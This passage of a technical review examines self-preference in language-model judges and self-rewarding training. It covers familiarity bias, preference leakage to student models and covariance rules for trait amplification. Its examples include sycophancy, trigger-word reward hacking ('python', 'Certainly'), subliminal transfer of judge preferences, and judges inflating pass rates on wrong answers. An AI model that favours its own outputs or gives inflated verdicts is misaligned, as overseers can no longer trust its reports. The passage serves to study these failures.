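One study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. It sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often models and people chose each answer. Four of the six models in the main analysis favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At similar differences in perplexity, four of the six chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, as would be expected if models favour their own answers because the text is familiar.

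The analysis leaves out GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study, because its perplexities were unavailable. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of pairs, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 42.5%. OASST-Pythia 12B, one of the models that strongly favoured probable text, slightly underrated its own answers compared with people, so a preference for familiar text doesn't always produce self-preference.

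Wataoka and colleagues also didn't alter any answers. Perplexity may vary with clarity, length or subject, and judges may respond to those rather than to perplexity itself. The researchers later tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as judges and found the same preference for probable text, but these tests included no answers written by those models.

Pombal and colleagues tested the explanation with yes/no requirements. If familiarity were the whole cause, a judge's overestimation ratio should be close to 1 when its own answers and other models' answers are equally probable. They also grouped answers by length and by whether the judge identified them as its own:

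| Judge's own answers | Ratio, instructions | Ratio, medical | Ratio, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Identified as its own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Not identified as its own | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |

On code, judges still preferred their own answers within the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The other three quarters provide little reliable information because they contained few of the judges' own answers. Familiarity may still contribute to self-preference, but it doesn't explain the code result by itself.

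The code results differ much more clearly by recognition, but the researchers didn't assign recognition at random, so a judge may be more willing to claim code it already thinks is correct. Length also matters, perhaps because errors are harder to find in long programs. The length results cover all twelve judges, including GPT-5, while the other rows cover nine open-weight models.

### Students trained on the judge's answers

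A judge can show a similar preference for answers from a model trained on the judge's own output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the resulting students in pairs.

The preference leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is when its own teacher judges than its average win rate under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

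| Teachers compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score averages the bias of two teachers, so it doesn't show how much comes from each. Gemini may account for most of it, or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student over the other's. The score also isn't compared with human judgments, so it measures a difference in preferences but can't show which teacher is right.

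The preference was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the student's training answers. For Mistral students trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when other models from the same series judged, and to 2.8% when models from a different series did. The score stayed at about 20% when the judge's student wrote the training answers for a second student, so the preference can survive another generation of training.

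The teacher models did no better than chance when asked to identify their students, while a small classifier identified which teacher a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy. A student's answers can therefore carry detectable traces of its teacher, and influence that teacher's grading, even when the teacher can't identify the student.

Some of those traces are stylistic. In a test with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. The score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed style, and to 11.2% when it changed only the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing style lowered the score only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The remaining score may come from content or from style that the rewriting missed.

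The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when students copied the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between two answers and the students learned from its choices through DPO. Self-rewarding training with DPO resembles the second case, so the 23.6% is a poor estimate of how strongly one round would pass on a judge's preferences. The 5.2% comes from one pair of teachers and one round of training.

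### When the judge wrote every candidate

In most of these experiments, the judge compares its own answer, or a student model's, with one from another source. In a self-rewarding round, the judge wrote every answer it compares, and the explanations for self-preference lead to different predictions for that case.

If a judge raises the score of every answer it recognizes by the same amount, the increase acts like general leniency. The winner and loser in each DPO pair would stay the same, as would the GRPO advantages. Only a filter with a fixed cutoff would give a different result. Labelling every answer as the judge's own should have the same effect, provided the label raises all scores equally.

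The prediction is the same if shared training raises the judge's scores for all four answers equally, since they come from the same model. But some answers may show the learned style more strongly. The judge would then favour the most typical ones, even though it is equally related to all four.

Familiarity preference predicts a change in the ranking, because a model finds some of its own answers more probable than others. Among the four answers to the tenant's question, C scored 4.6 and D scored 4.8. If C is the most predictable and gains 0.3 points as a result, it beats D. Recognition by content could also change the ranking. If the model usually gets the legal deadline wrong, the one answer with the correct deadline would look least like its own work and might lose because of that.

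## Theory of which rater errors reach the trained model

DPO and GRPO learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If a judge's error raises or lowers the scores of all those answers equally, the comparisons stay the same and the error doesn't affect the policy. An error that favours some of the answers over others can change what the policy learns to write.

### Errors that cancel within a prompt

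To describe individual answers, the earlier equation for a judge's score needs a fourth term:

score = quality − severity + self term + error specific to the answer

When one judge grades four answers that it also wrote, its severity and the self term shift all four scores by the same amount. This shift doesn't change the DPO pair, however large it is. It also cancels out of the GRPO advantages, because the group's mean moves by the same amount and the standard deviation stays the same.

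Rafailov and colleagues proved a more general result. Two sets of scores lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A judge can therefore be lenient on legal questions and severe on poems without affecting the result. The best policy here is the one that maximizes the average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference policy:

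π_new(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels.

Drift in severity cancels as well, if the same version of the model grades all the answers to a prompt. GRPO also removes changes of scale. If a judge halves every gap between scores, the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation they are divided by also halves.

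A judge's bonus for its own work matters once the policy's answers compete with someone else's. Suppose a developer adds a lawyer's answer to the tenant's question. The lawyer's answer deserves 4.9, and the policy's best answer, D, deserves 4.8. If the judge adds 0.2 to each of its own answers, D scores 5.0 and ranks first. DPO on the best and worst answers then trains the policy to prefer D over A, instead of the lawyer's answer over A.

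### When leniency does harm

Real scales have a top score, which breaks the cancellation. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the scores of the four answers, but can't give more than 5:

| Answer | Fair score | Lenient score | GRPO advantage, fair | GRPO advantage, lenient | Filter at 4.5, fair | Filter at 4.5, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.7 | −1.58 | −1.65 | out | out |
| B | 4.1 | 4.6 | −0.12 | +0.05 | out | in |
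| C | 4.6 | 5.0 | +0.69 | +0.80 | in | in |
| D | 4.8 | 5.0 | +1.01 | +0.80 | in | in |

C and D now tie, so DPO has to pick its winner arbitrarily. GRPO no longer favours D over C, and it slightly encourages B instead of slightly discouraging it. The filter admits three answers instead of two, and it would have admitted the third even if the scale had no upper limit, because a fixed cutoff doesn't compare the answers with one another.

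Ties are common on short scales even without extra leniency. *IPO* (2025) tested the self-rewarding method's scores on pairs of answers with a known winner and found that the model often gave both answers the same score. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a later variant of the method, still limits scores to five points.

A cutoff can also become outdated during training. *Align-SLM* (2024) used a separate language model to score a speech model's possible continuations of a recording. More than half of the original model's continuations scored 2, so the researchers treated a 1 as a rejection and a 3 or higher as a success. Scores rose after the first round of DPO, so more continuations passed the same cutoff. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the speech improved or just better matched the scoring model's preferences.

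Leniency also fails to cancel out when a reward multiplies two scores, as in the *SIGMA* method. The answer that earned 0.6 in the earlier example met four of five rubric items and complied with six of eight sections. An answer that meets three items and complies with all eight sections also earns 0.6. If the judge wrongly passes one more rubric item in each, the rewards become 0.75 and 0.80, so the second answer scores higher when the two should tie.

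#### Pass/fail verdicts

With pass/fail grading, leniency can't add the same amount to every answer, because an answer that already passes can't score any higher. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its discrimination is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers* that subtracting the group mean removes the false-positive rate itself but leaves the learning signal multiplied by the judge's discrimination.

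Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 0.60. If it becomes one logit more lenient, it accepts about 92% and 40%, and its discrimination falls to 0.51. After another logit, it accepts about 97% and 65%, and its discrimination falls to 0.32. GRPO recovers part of the loss because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group where half the answers are correct, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers falls from 1.20 to 1.08 and then to 0.81.

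According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), accuracy during GRPO training rises when the judge's discrimination is positive, drifts when it is zero and falls when it is negative. This result assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

Experiments only roughly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions, which leaves a discrimination of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% accuracy, compared with 75.85% without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although under the theory a discrimination of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

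Leniency also changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. A one-point improvement in the pass rate counts more than twice as much on a prompt with a 95% pass rate as on one at 50%. At 95%, however, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no failures, and a group with identical verdicts provides no training signal.

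### Judges with different standards

Severity cancels only if the same judge, or the same set of judges, grades every answer to a prompt. Suppose one judge adds 0.4 to every score and another subtracts 0.4. If answer B deserves 4.1 and answer C deserves 4.6, but the lenient judge grades B and the severe judge grades C, then B gets 4.5 and C gets 4.2. The order reverses whenever the difference in severity favours the weaker answer and is larger than the difference in quality.

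Differences of this size are realistic. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart out of 1,000, which would be 1.1 points on a five-point scale, enough to place answer A above answer B. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) gives an extreme example from peer review, in which one reviewer always scores between 0.6 and 1 and another between 0 and 0.4. Any paper sent to the lenient reviewer outscores any paper sent to the severe one.

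If a developer assigns judges to answers at random, the reversals act as random noise over many prompts. But if a lenient judge tends to receive one kind of answer, such as long ones, training rewards that kind of answer. A developer can avoid both problems and still use several judges by having a single judge grade all the answers to a given prompt.

### The traits that training strengthens

Some errors do differ between answers to the same prompt. Whether such an error changes the policy's behaviour depends on a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Over one small update, the share of answers with a given trait changes by approximately

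change in share = Cov(trait, score) / β = p(1 − p) · (mean score with the trait − mean score without it) / β

where p is the share of answers that have the trait before the update. The covariance is taken among the policy's answers to one prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this rule from the formula for the best policy, though they use β for the inverse of the quantity here.

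Suppose answers B and C warn the tenant that the deadline depends on where they live, and A and D don't. The average scores are 4.35 with the warning and 4.00 without it. If the policy writes the four answers equally often and β is 5, the rule predicts that the share of answers with the warning will rise from 50% to 51.8%. The exact formula gives 51.5%.

If the judge penalizes hedging by taking 0.5 off both answers with the warning, their average falls to 3.85, below that of the other two, and the share drops to about 49%. Training then discourages a useful warning. Taking 0.5 off all four answers would have no effect.

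Halo works in the same way. If raters give well-ordered answers an undeserved 0.4 points for accuracy, and half the answers are well ordered (p = 0.5), halo alone adds 0.25 × 0.4 / β to the growth of that style. The effect would be much smaller if 1% or 99% of the answers were well ordered, because p(1 − p) would be about 0.01 instead of 0.25.

Random errors unrelated to any trait average out over many prompts, but a small consistent error doesn't. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate this with human raters whose preferences shift under stress. If stress affects a fifth of the ratings and raises the preference for one kind of answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, no matter how many ratings the developer collects. The corresponding difference in reward is only 0.12, but with β at 0.1, the best policy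 multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker for an arithmetic task wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy initially used the trigger word and how much using it raised the reward, much as the covariance rule predicts.

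#### Where the rule stops working

The rule compares average scores, which is reliable only for small updates. Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose that among answers with a trait, nine in ten score 3 and one in ten scores 5, while every answer without the trait scores 3.5. Answers with the trait average only 3.2, and under weak optimization (β = 5) the trait becomes less common. Under strong optimization (β = 0.5), it becomes more common because the policy concentrates on the answers that score 5. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the best of several answers, where a trait becomes more common if it is common among the top-ranked answers.

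Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the score is still below the policy's average. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even speed up learning when that answer is more probable than the best one, because the policy may otherwise settle on it for a long time. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, although they also report experiments with language models.

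A trait can grow in a neural network even when none of the answers display it, because all answers depend on the same weights. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two small models write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for a particular animal, and each list's score was the probability the judge gave it. They compared each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal.

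The students' preferences shifted towards their own judge's animal in 17 of the 46 valid experiments, after a correction for multiple comparisons. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. When the researchers gave both runs the average of the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared in both experiments where they tried it. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the lists was enough to transfer the preference.

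For such hidden traits, the relevant covariance is between an answer's score and how much training on that answer would shift the trait. Kim and Choi predicted the direction of change in 59 of 60 short stretches of training when they recalculated this covariance during training. The covariance at the start did not predict how individual runs would end.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

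Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues used the covariance rule to explain why RLHF can increase it. If raters favour agreement, the reward model learns to score agreeing answers higher, and training makes those answers more common. The effect is weak on questions where the model almost always agrees with the user or almost always corrects them, because p(1 − p) is small when p, the probability of agreeing, is near 0 or 1.

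They tested the explanation on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers to each question. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

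The reward models weren't biased towards agreement on most questions, so an average over all the questions could have hidden the bias on the rest. Similarly, a judge with no self-preference on average could still strengthen a habit on one kind of prompt and weaken it on another.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. In self-rewarding training, the judge writes every answer, so a detector of the judge's own work would flag them all and be useless. The developer would need to detect the particular feature that the judge overvalues.

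In this analysis, the raters and the reward model stay fixed while the policy learns. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge also changes, so a preference for familiar answers can reinforce itself.

### How a familiarity preference compounds

The following model of that feedback is a new derivation and has not been published. It assumes the judge prefers familiar text to some degree, as several of the experiments on probable text suggest.

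Suppose the policy has two ways to answer the tenant, a familiar answer with a small mistake and a better answer that it writes less often. Let L be the log-odds of the familiar answer:

L = log( π(familiar) / π(better) )

In round t, the judge rewards both quality and familiarity:

r_t(y) = quality(y) + λ · log π_t(y)

The constant λ sets the strength of the familiarity preference. Each round updates the policy in proportion to π_t(y) · exp( r_t(y)/β ), with the previous policy as the reference. Taking the log of the ratio between the two answers gives

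L(t+1) = (1 + a) · L(t) + d

where a = λ/β, and d is the familiar answer's quality minus the better answer's quality, divided by β. The quality difference is negative, so d pulls L down, while the familiarity preference multiplies whatever lead the familiar answer already has.

With λ = 0.2, β = 1 and a quality difference of −0.1, a is 0.2 and d is −0.1. The table compares a judge that changes with the policy with one frozen at the start, for two initial values of L:

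| Round | Start at 1.0, changing judge | Start at 1.0, frozen judge | Start at 0.3, changing judge | Start at 0.3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 2.00 | −0.74 | −0.10 |

When L starts at 1.0, the changing judge raises the familiar answer's probability from 73% to 85% in five rounds. The frozen judge raises it to 82%, because it adds the same 0.1 to L each round. Without any familiarity preference, L would have fallen to 0.5, a probability of 62%. When L starts at 0.3 with the changing judge, the better answer becomes as probable as the familiar one after five rounds, and the judge's preference then begins to favour it.

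The tipping point is the value of L at which the two forces balance:

L* = −d/a = quality gap / λ = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

The familiar answer gains above 0.5, and the better answer gains below it. β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, drops out of this formula, so raising it slows the process without changing which answer gains. Freezing the judge at the start likewise doesn't change which answer gains, but makes growth linear instead of exponential.

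#### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the judge measures quality without error, that λ stays constant, and that each round reaches the best policy exactly, and it treats each prompt separately. DPO and GRPO don't follow the recurrence exactly, since DPO ignores the size of a score difference and GRPO rescales it. They should still have the same tipping point if they compare only these two answers, because the familiar answer gets the higher score only when L is above L*.

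The choice of reference policy matters more. If every round uses the original policy as the reference, the equation becomes

L(t+1) = L(0) + a · L(t) + d

L then rises from 1.0 to 1.10 and 1.12, and levels off at 1.125. The familiar answer still gains, but L does not grow without limit as long as λ is smaller than β.

Nobody has measured λ for a judge in a self-rewarding loop, so the numbers in the table are only an illustration. Answer length also affects the speed of compounding. Wataoka and colleagues measured familiarity as an average per token. If a judge responds to that average, λ for a 300-token answer is 1/300 of the per-token effect, and compounding could take far more than five rounds.

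### Guarantees for self-rewarding training

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. Their reward is the log-probability of an answer, which corresponds to λ = 1 with no quality term. The theorem concerns how confident the policy becomes in its most probable answer.

They measure the starting point with a condition number κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the top answer. If the top answer to every prompt has a probability of 5%, κ is 20. With n answer pairs per round, a single round can leave the policy unsure of its top answer on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ/n). After T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

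1/(γ δ √n) · [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability of the top answer across all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the policy eventually gives the top answer a high probability even if that probability was very low at first.

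The theorem doesn't support Fu and colleagues' description of this as self-correction and a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, because neither the reward nor the bound includes quality. Without a quality term, the recurrence becomes L(t+1) = (1 + 1/β) · L(t). If β is 5 and the policy gives a wrong deadline 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong deadline reaches 73% after five rounds. A right deadline that started at 60% would also reach 73%. The guarantee therefore implies better answers only if the policy's most probable answers are already good. Yuan and colleagues' judge writes out a score against a list of criteria, and that score may contain information about quality that the log-probability lacks.

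He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reach a less optimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. They analyse training in which an answer earns a reward if it matches the policy's majority answer. If the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 1 geometrically, whether it is right or wrong. Their analysis excludes general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues'.

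They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Errors on one prompt don't always spread to others, though. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. A theory that treats every prompt separately, like the recurrence for L, can't predict this improvement.

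## Training runs in which the model is its own judge

If a judge prefers familiar text, that preference could compound each round, as the model in the previous section predicts. The judge could also improve along with the policy, as Yuan and colleagues hoped. In actual training runs, some judges became more accurate, while others gave higher and higher scores to answers that were no better.

### Early runs

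*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended Yuan and colleagues' method by training the model's grading as well as its writing. Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each one 11 times on the same five-point rubric. For the answer whose grades varied most, the model compared its own written judgments in pairs and picked the more accurate one in each pair. The paper calls this third role the meta-judge. DPO trained the model on the preferred answers in all four rounds and on the preferred judgments in the first two.

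The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Initial fine-tuning on grading examples raised it to 25.5%, and the same loop without a meta-judge reached 35.5%. GPT-4 again judged the comparisons.

The judge also became more lenient. Its mean score on a fixed set of answers from the starting model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 after two rounds, so better answers can't explain the rise. The meta-judge is the likely cause. When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time before training and 97.7% after one round, so the loop was training the judge to give high scores. When the two scores were equal, the meta-judge picked the judgment it saw first 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%.

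A lenient judge raises the scores of both answers in a DPO pair, so the leniency cancels out until scores reach the top of the scale. The average score was 4.7 out of 5, and the paper reports that the crowding near 5 made answers harder to tell apart. The policy's higher win rate also doesn't show that the judge improved much. On 170 pairs of answers, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 56.0% to 57.4%. Agreement was higher, at 64.5%, on pairs made of the answers each judge scored highest and lowest, but the judge from the loop without a meta-judge reached 64.4% on such pairs.

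#### Fading gains and a consistency penalty

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran the loop on two smaller models and found that its benefits could fade or reverse. In their main runs, the model didn't write out a grade. An answer's reward was the increase in its log-probability since the start of training:

reward = log π_t(answer) − log π_0(answer)

They chose this reward because models of this size grade poorly when asked for a written score. When they tried written scores, performance fell in the first round.

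To make training more cautious, Wang and colleagues had the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five answers to each prompt. They converted the agreement between the two rankings into a consistency rate C, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means opposite ones. The loss then becomes

C · loss(best over worst) + (1 − C) · loss(worst over best)

If C is 0.73, training stops widening the model's preference for the winner once that preference reaches 73% on the DPO loss's probability scale, whereas ordinary DPO has no such stopping point. The researchers average C over all prompts, so the penalty weakens training on every pair in the round, not just the doubtful ones.

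The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, social reasoning and mathematics questions. The external judge was a reward model that had access to the correct answers.

| Model and source of rewards | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, itself | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3, itself with the penalty | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% |
| Llama 3, external judge | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |
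| Llama 2, itself | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama 2, itself with the penalty | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Llama 2, external judge | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

Without the penalty, Llama 3's rankings were very inconsistent. The models before and after the first round chose the same best and worst answers for only 3% of prompts, less than the 5% expected from two random rankings of five answers. With the penalty, agreement was 19% in the first round and 59% in the second.

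Consistent rankings can still be inaccurate. If a model favoured its own typical phrasing in both rounds, its rankings would agree and C would be high, so the penalty would hardly weaken that bias. The penalty protects mainly against preferences that change between rounds. Comparing rankings with those of the external judge instead of the previous model raised Llama 2's accuracy after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made almost no difference for Llama 3.

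#### Ten rounds of revision without training

Scores can inflate even when the model's weights never change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate text, criticize their own translations and revise them, for ten rounds. A model kept a revision only if its own score for the text went up. Scores ran from −25 for a very poor translation to 0 for a perfect one.

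GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own successive translations steadily higher scores, while an automatic comparison with reference translations showed almost no improvement. One source sentence was about mice that had recovered from diabetes. GPT-4's first translation reversed the meaning, and so did the next two, which mostly replaced words with synonyms. GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to 0, but the human score was −11 for both the first version and the last.

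One graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models. The table shows how far each model's own score exceeded the student's, on average:

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |

Xu and colleagues describe this as amplified self-bias, but the rule for keeping revisions would inflate even an impartial judge's scores. Suppose all eleven versions of a translation are equally good and the judge's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The version with the highest score would be overrated by about 6.3 points on average, close to GPT-4's increase of 6.5. Yuan and colleagues' loop also selects the answer with the highest score, so it has the same problem.

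Revision did help when omissions were easy to detect. In a task that required sentences containing about 30 given words, GPT-3.5 included all the words in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% after five rounds. Its estimate of the improvement was still much too high.

### Pass rates that rose while accuracy stayed flat

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the clearest failure so far. In each round, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and judged each answer correct or incorrect without seeing the official one. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A separate program compared the final answers with the official ones, but the model never received the results.

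These problems are normally easy for the model, so Zhou lowered its accuracy to about 21% by turning off its reasoning mode and asking for only a final answer and a short explanation. The setup is artificial, but it stands in for tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where mistakes are common and the researcher has an answer key.

After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Training widened the gap between pass rate and accuracy from 51 points to 74. When Zhou continued for five rounds on a smaller set of problems, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't change significantly.

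At the start, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. If the training problems resembled the test problems, about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Most DPO pairs would then have taught the model to prefer one wrong answer over another. By the end of one run, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, and its discrimination (the difference between the two acceptance rates) had fallen from 0.31 to 0.06.

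The rise didn't depend on the judge becoming more lenient. On a sample of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's early wrong answers and 89% of its later ones. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Freezing the judge to prevent drift would therefore not have avoided this problem.

#### The exact-match control

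Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and data but used the official answers to decide which answer won. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat, while training on the official answers raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap by less than 1 point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. The small gain in accuracy also suggests that even perfect verdicts couldn't have taught the model much in two rounds under these conditions.

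#### How large the gap can get

The gap between the pass rate and accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong and how the judge treats them:

gap = (1 − accuracy) · false-positive rate − accuracy · share of correct answers rejected

The judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, which happens when the judge accepts every answer. The pass rate can be up to 80 points too high when 20% of answers are correct, but only 10 points too high when 90% are.

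| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
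| Qwen3 4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but it follows from the definition of the gap as long as accuracy stays the same. The empirical finding is that the low-accuracy runs came close to it. The small gap in the third row, which comes from a single run, is less reassuring than it looks. The gap was small because few answers were wrong, and the judge still accepted more than half of those wrong answers.

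#### The same loop with Gemma

Zhou then used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Run | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 81.3% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 86.3% | 24.2% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 65.2% | 59.8% | 24.2% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 81.6% | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 64.1% | 24.2% | 24.2% |

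Runs 1, 2 and 4 inflated, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Their answers also grew longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Qwen's accepted mistakes had become shorter, so a filter for long answers would have caught the problem in these runs but not in Qwen's. Runs 3 and 5 didn't inflate, so a developer who tried the loop once could easily have concluded that it was safe.

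### Why these runs don't isolate self-preference

To separate self-preference from general leniency and plain error during training, researchers would need to have the same judge grade equally good answers from other models before and after each round. None of the training or revision runs described here includes this comparison.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* measured the rise in scores only on answers from the judge's own starting model, so it can't show whether scores for other authors' answers would have risen as much. Wang and colleagues tested their models' rankings on RewardBench, a benchmark of answers the models hadn't written, but didn't compare how a model judged its own answers with how it judged equally good ones by other authors.

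Zhou's results suggest that ordinary error plays a large part. Judges from other families, which self-preference should not affect, also accepted more of Qwen's wrong answers after training. The log-odds of accepting a wrong answer rose by 1.6 for Qwen's own judge, 1.2 for a Gemma judge and 0.35 for a Llama judge. The larger rise for Qwen's judge is consistent with self-preference, but the policy trained on that judge's verdicts and would have learned the judge's particular weaknesses even if the judge were impartial.

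### Preferences that travel through scores alone

A judge can also pass on a preference unrelated to the task. In 17 of 46 experiments, Kim and Choi found that a preference for an animal transferred to the policy through the judge's scores on meaningless lists.

The shifts were small and rarely affected the answers a user would see. Kim and Choi sampled answers from twelve of the experiments. In two of these, the policy's choice of animal moved towards the judge's, by less than one percentage point each time. Neither result remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

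They then gave the judges preferences that would matter more in practice, such as for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The policy still wrote only invented words or numbers. In seven of twelve experiments, its description of its own manner shifted significantly at some point during training. By the end, four of the twelve had moved towards the judge's preference and two had moved away from it, so a developer couldn't predict the direction of a shift from the judge's preference alone. The largest shift was towards harshness, but no experiment moved the policy's choices, as measured by its answer probabilities, by more than about one percentage point.

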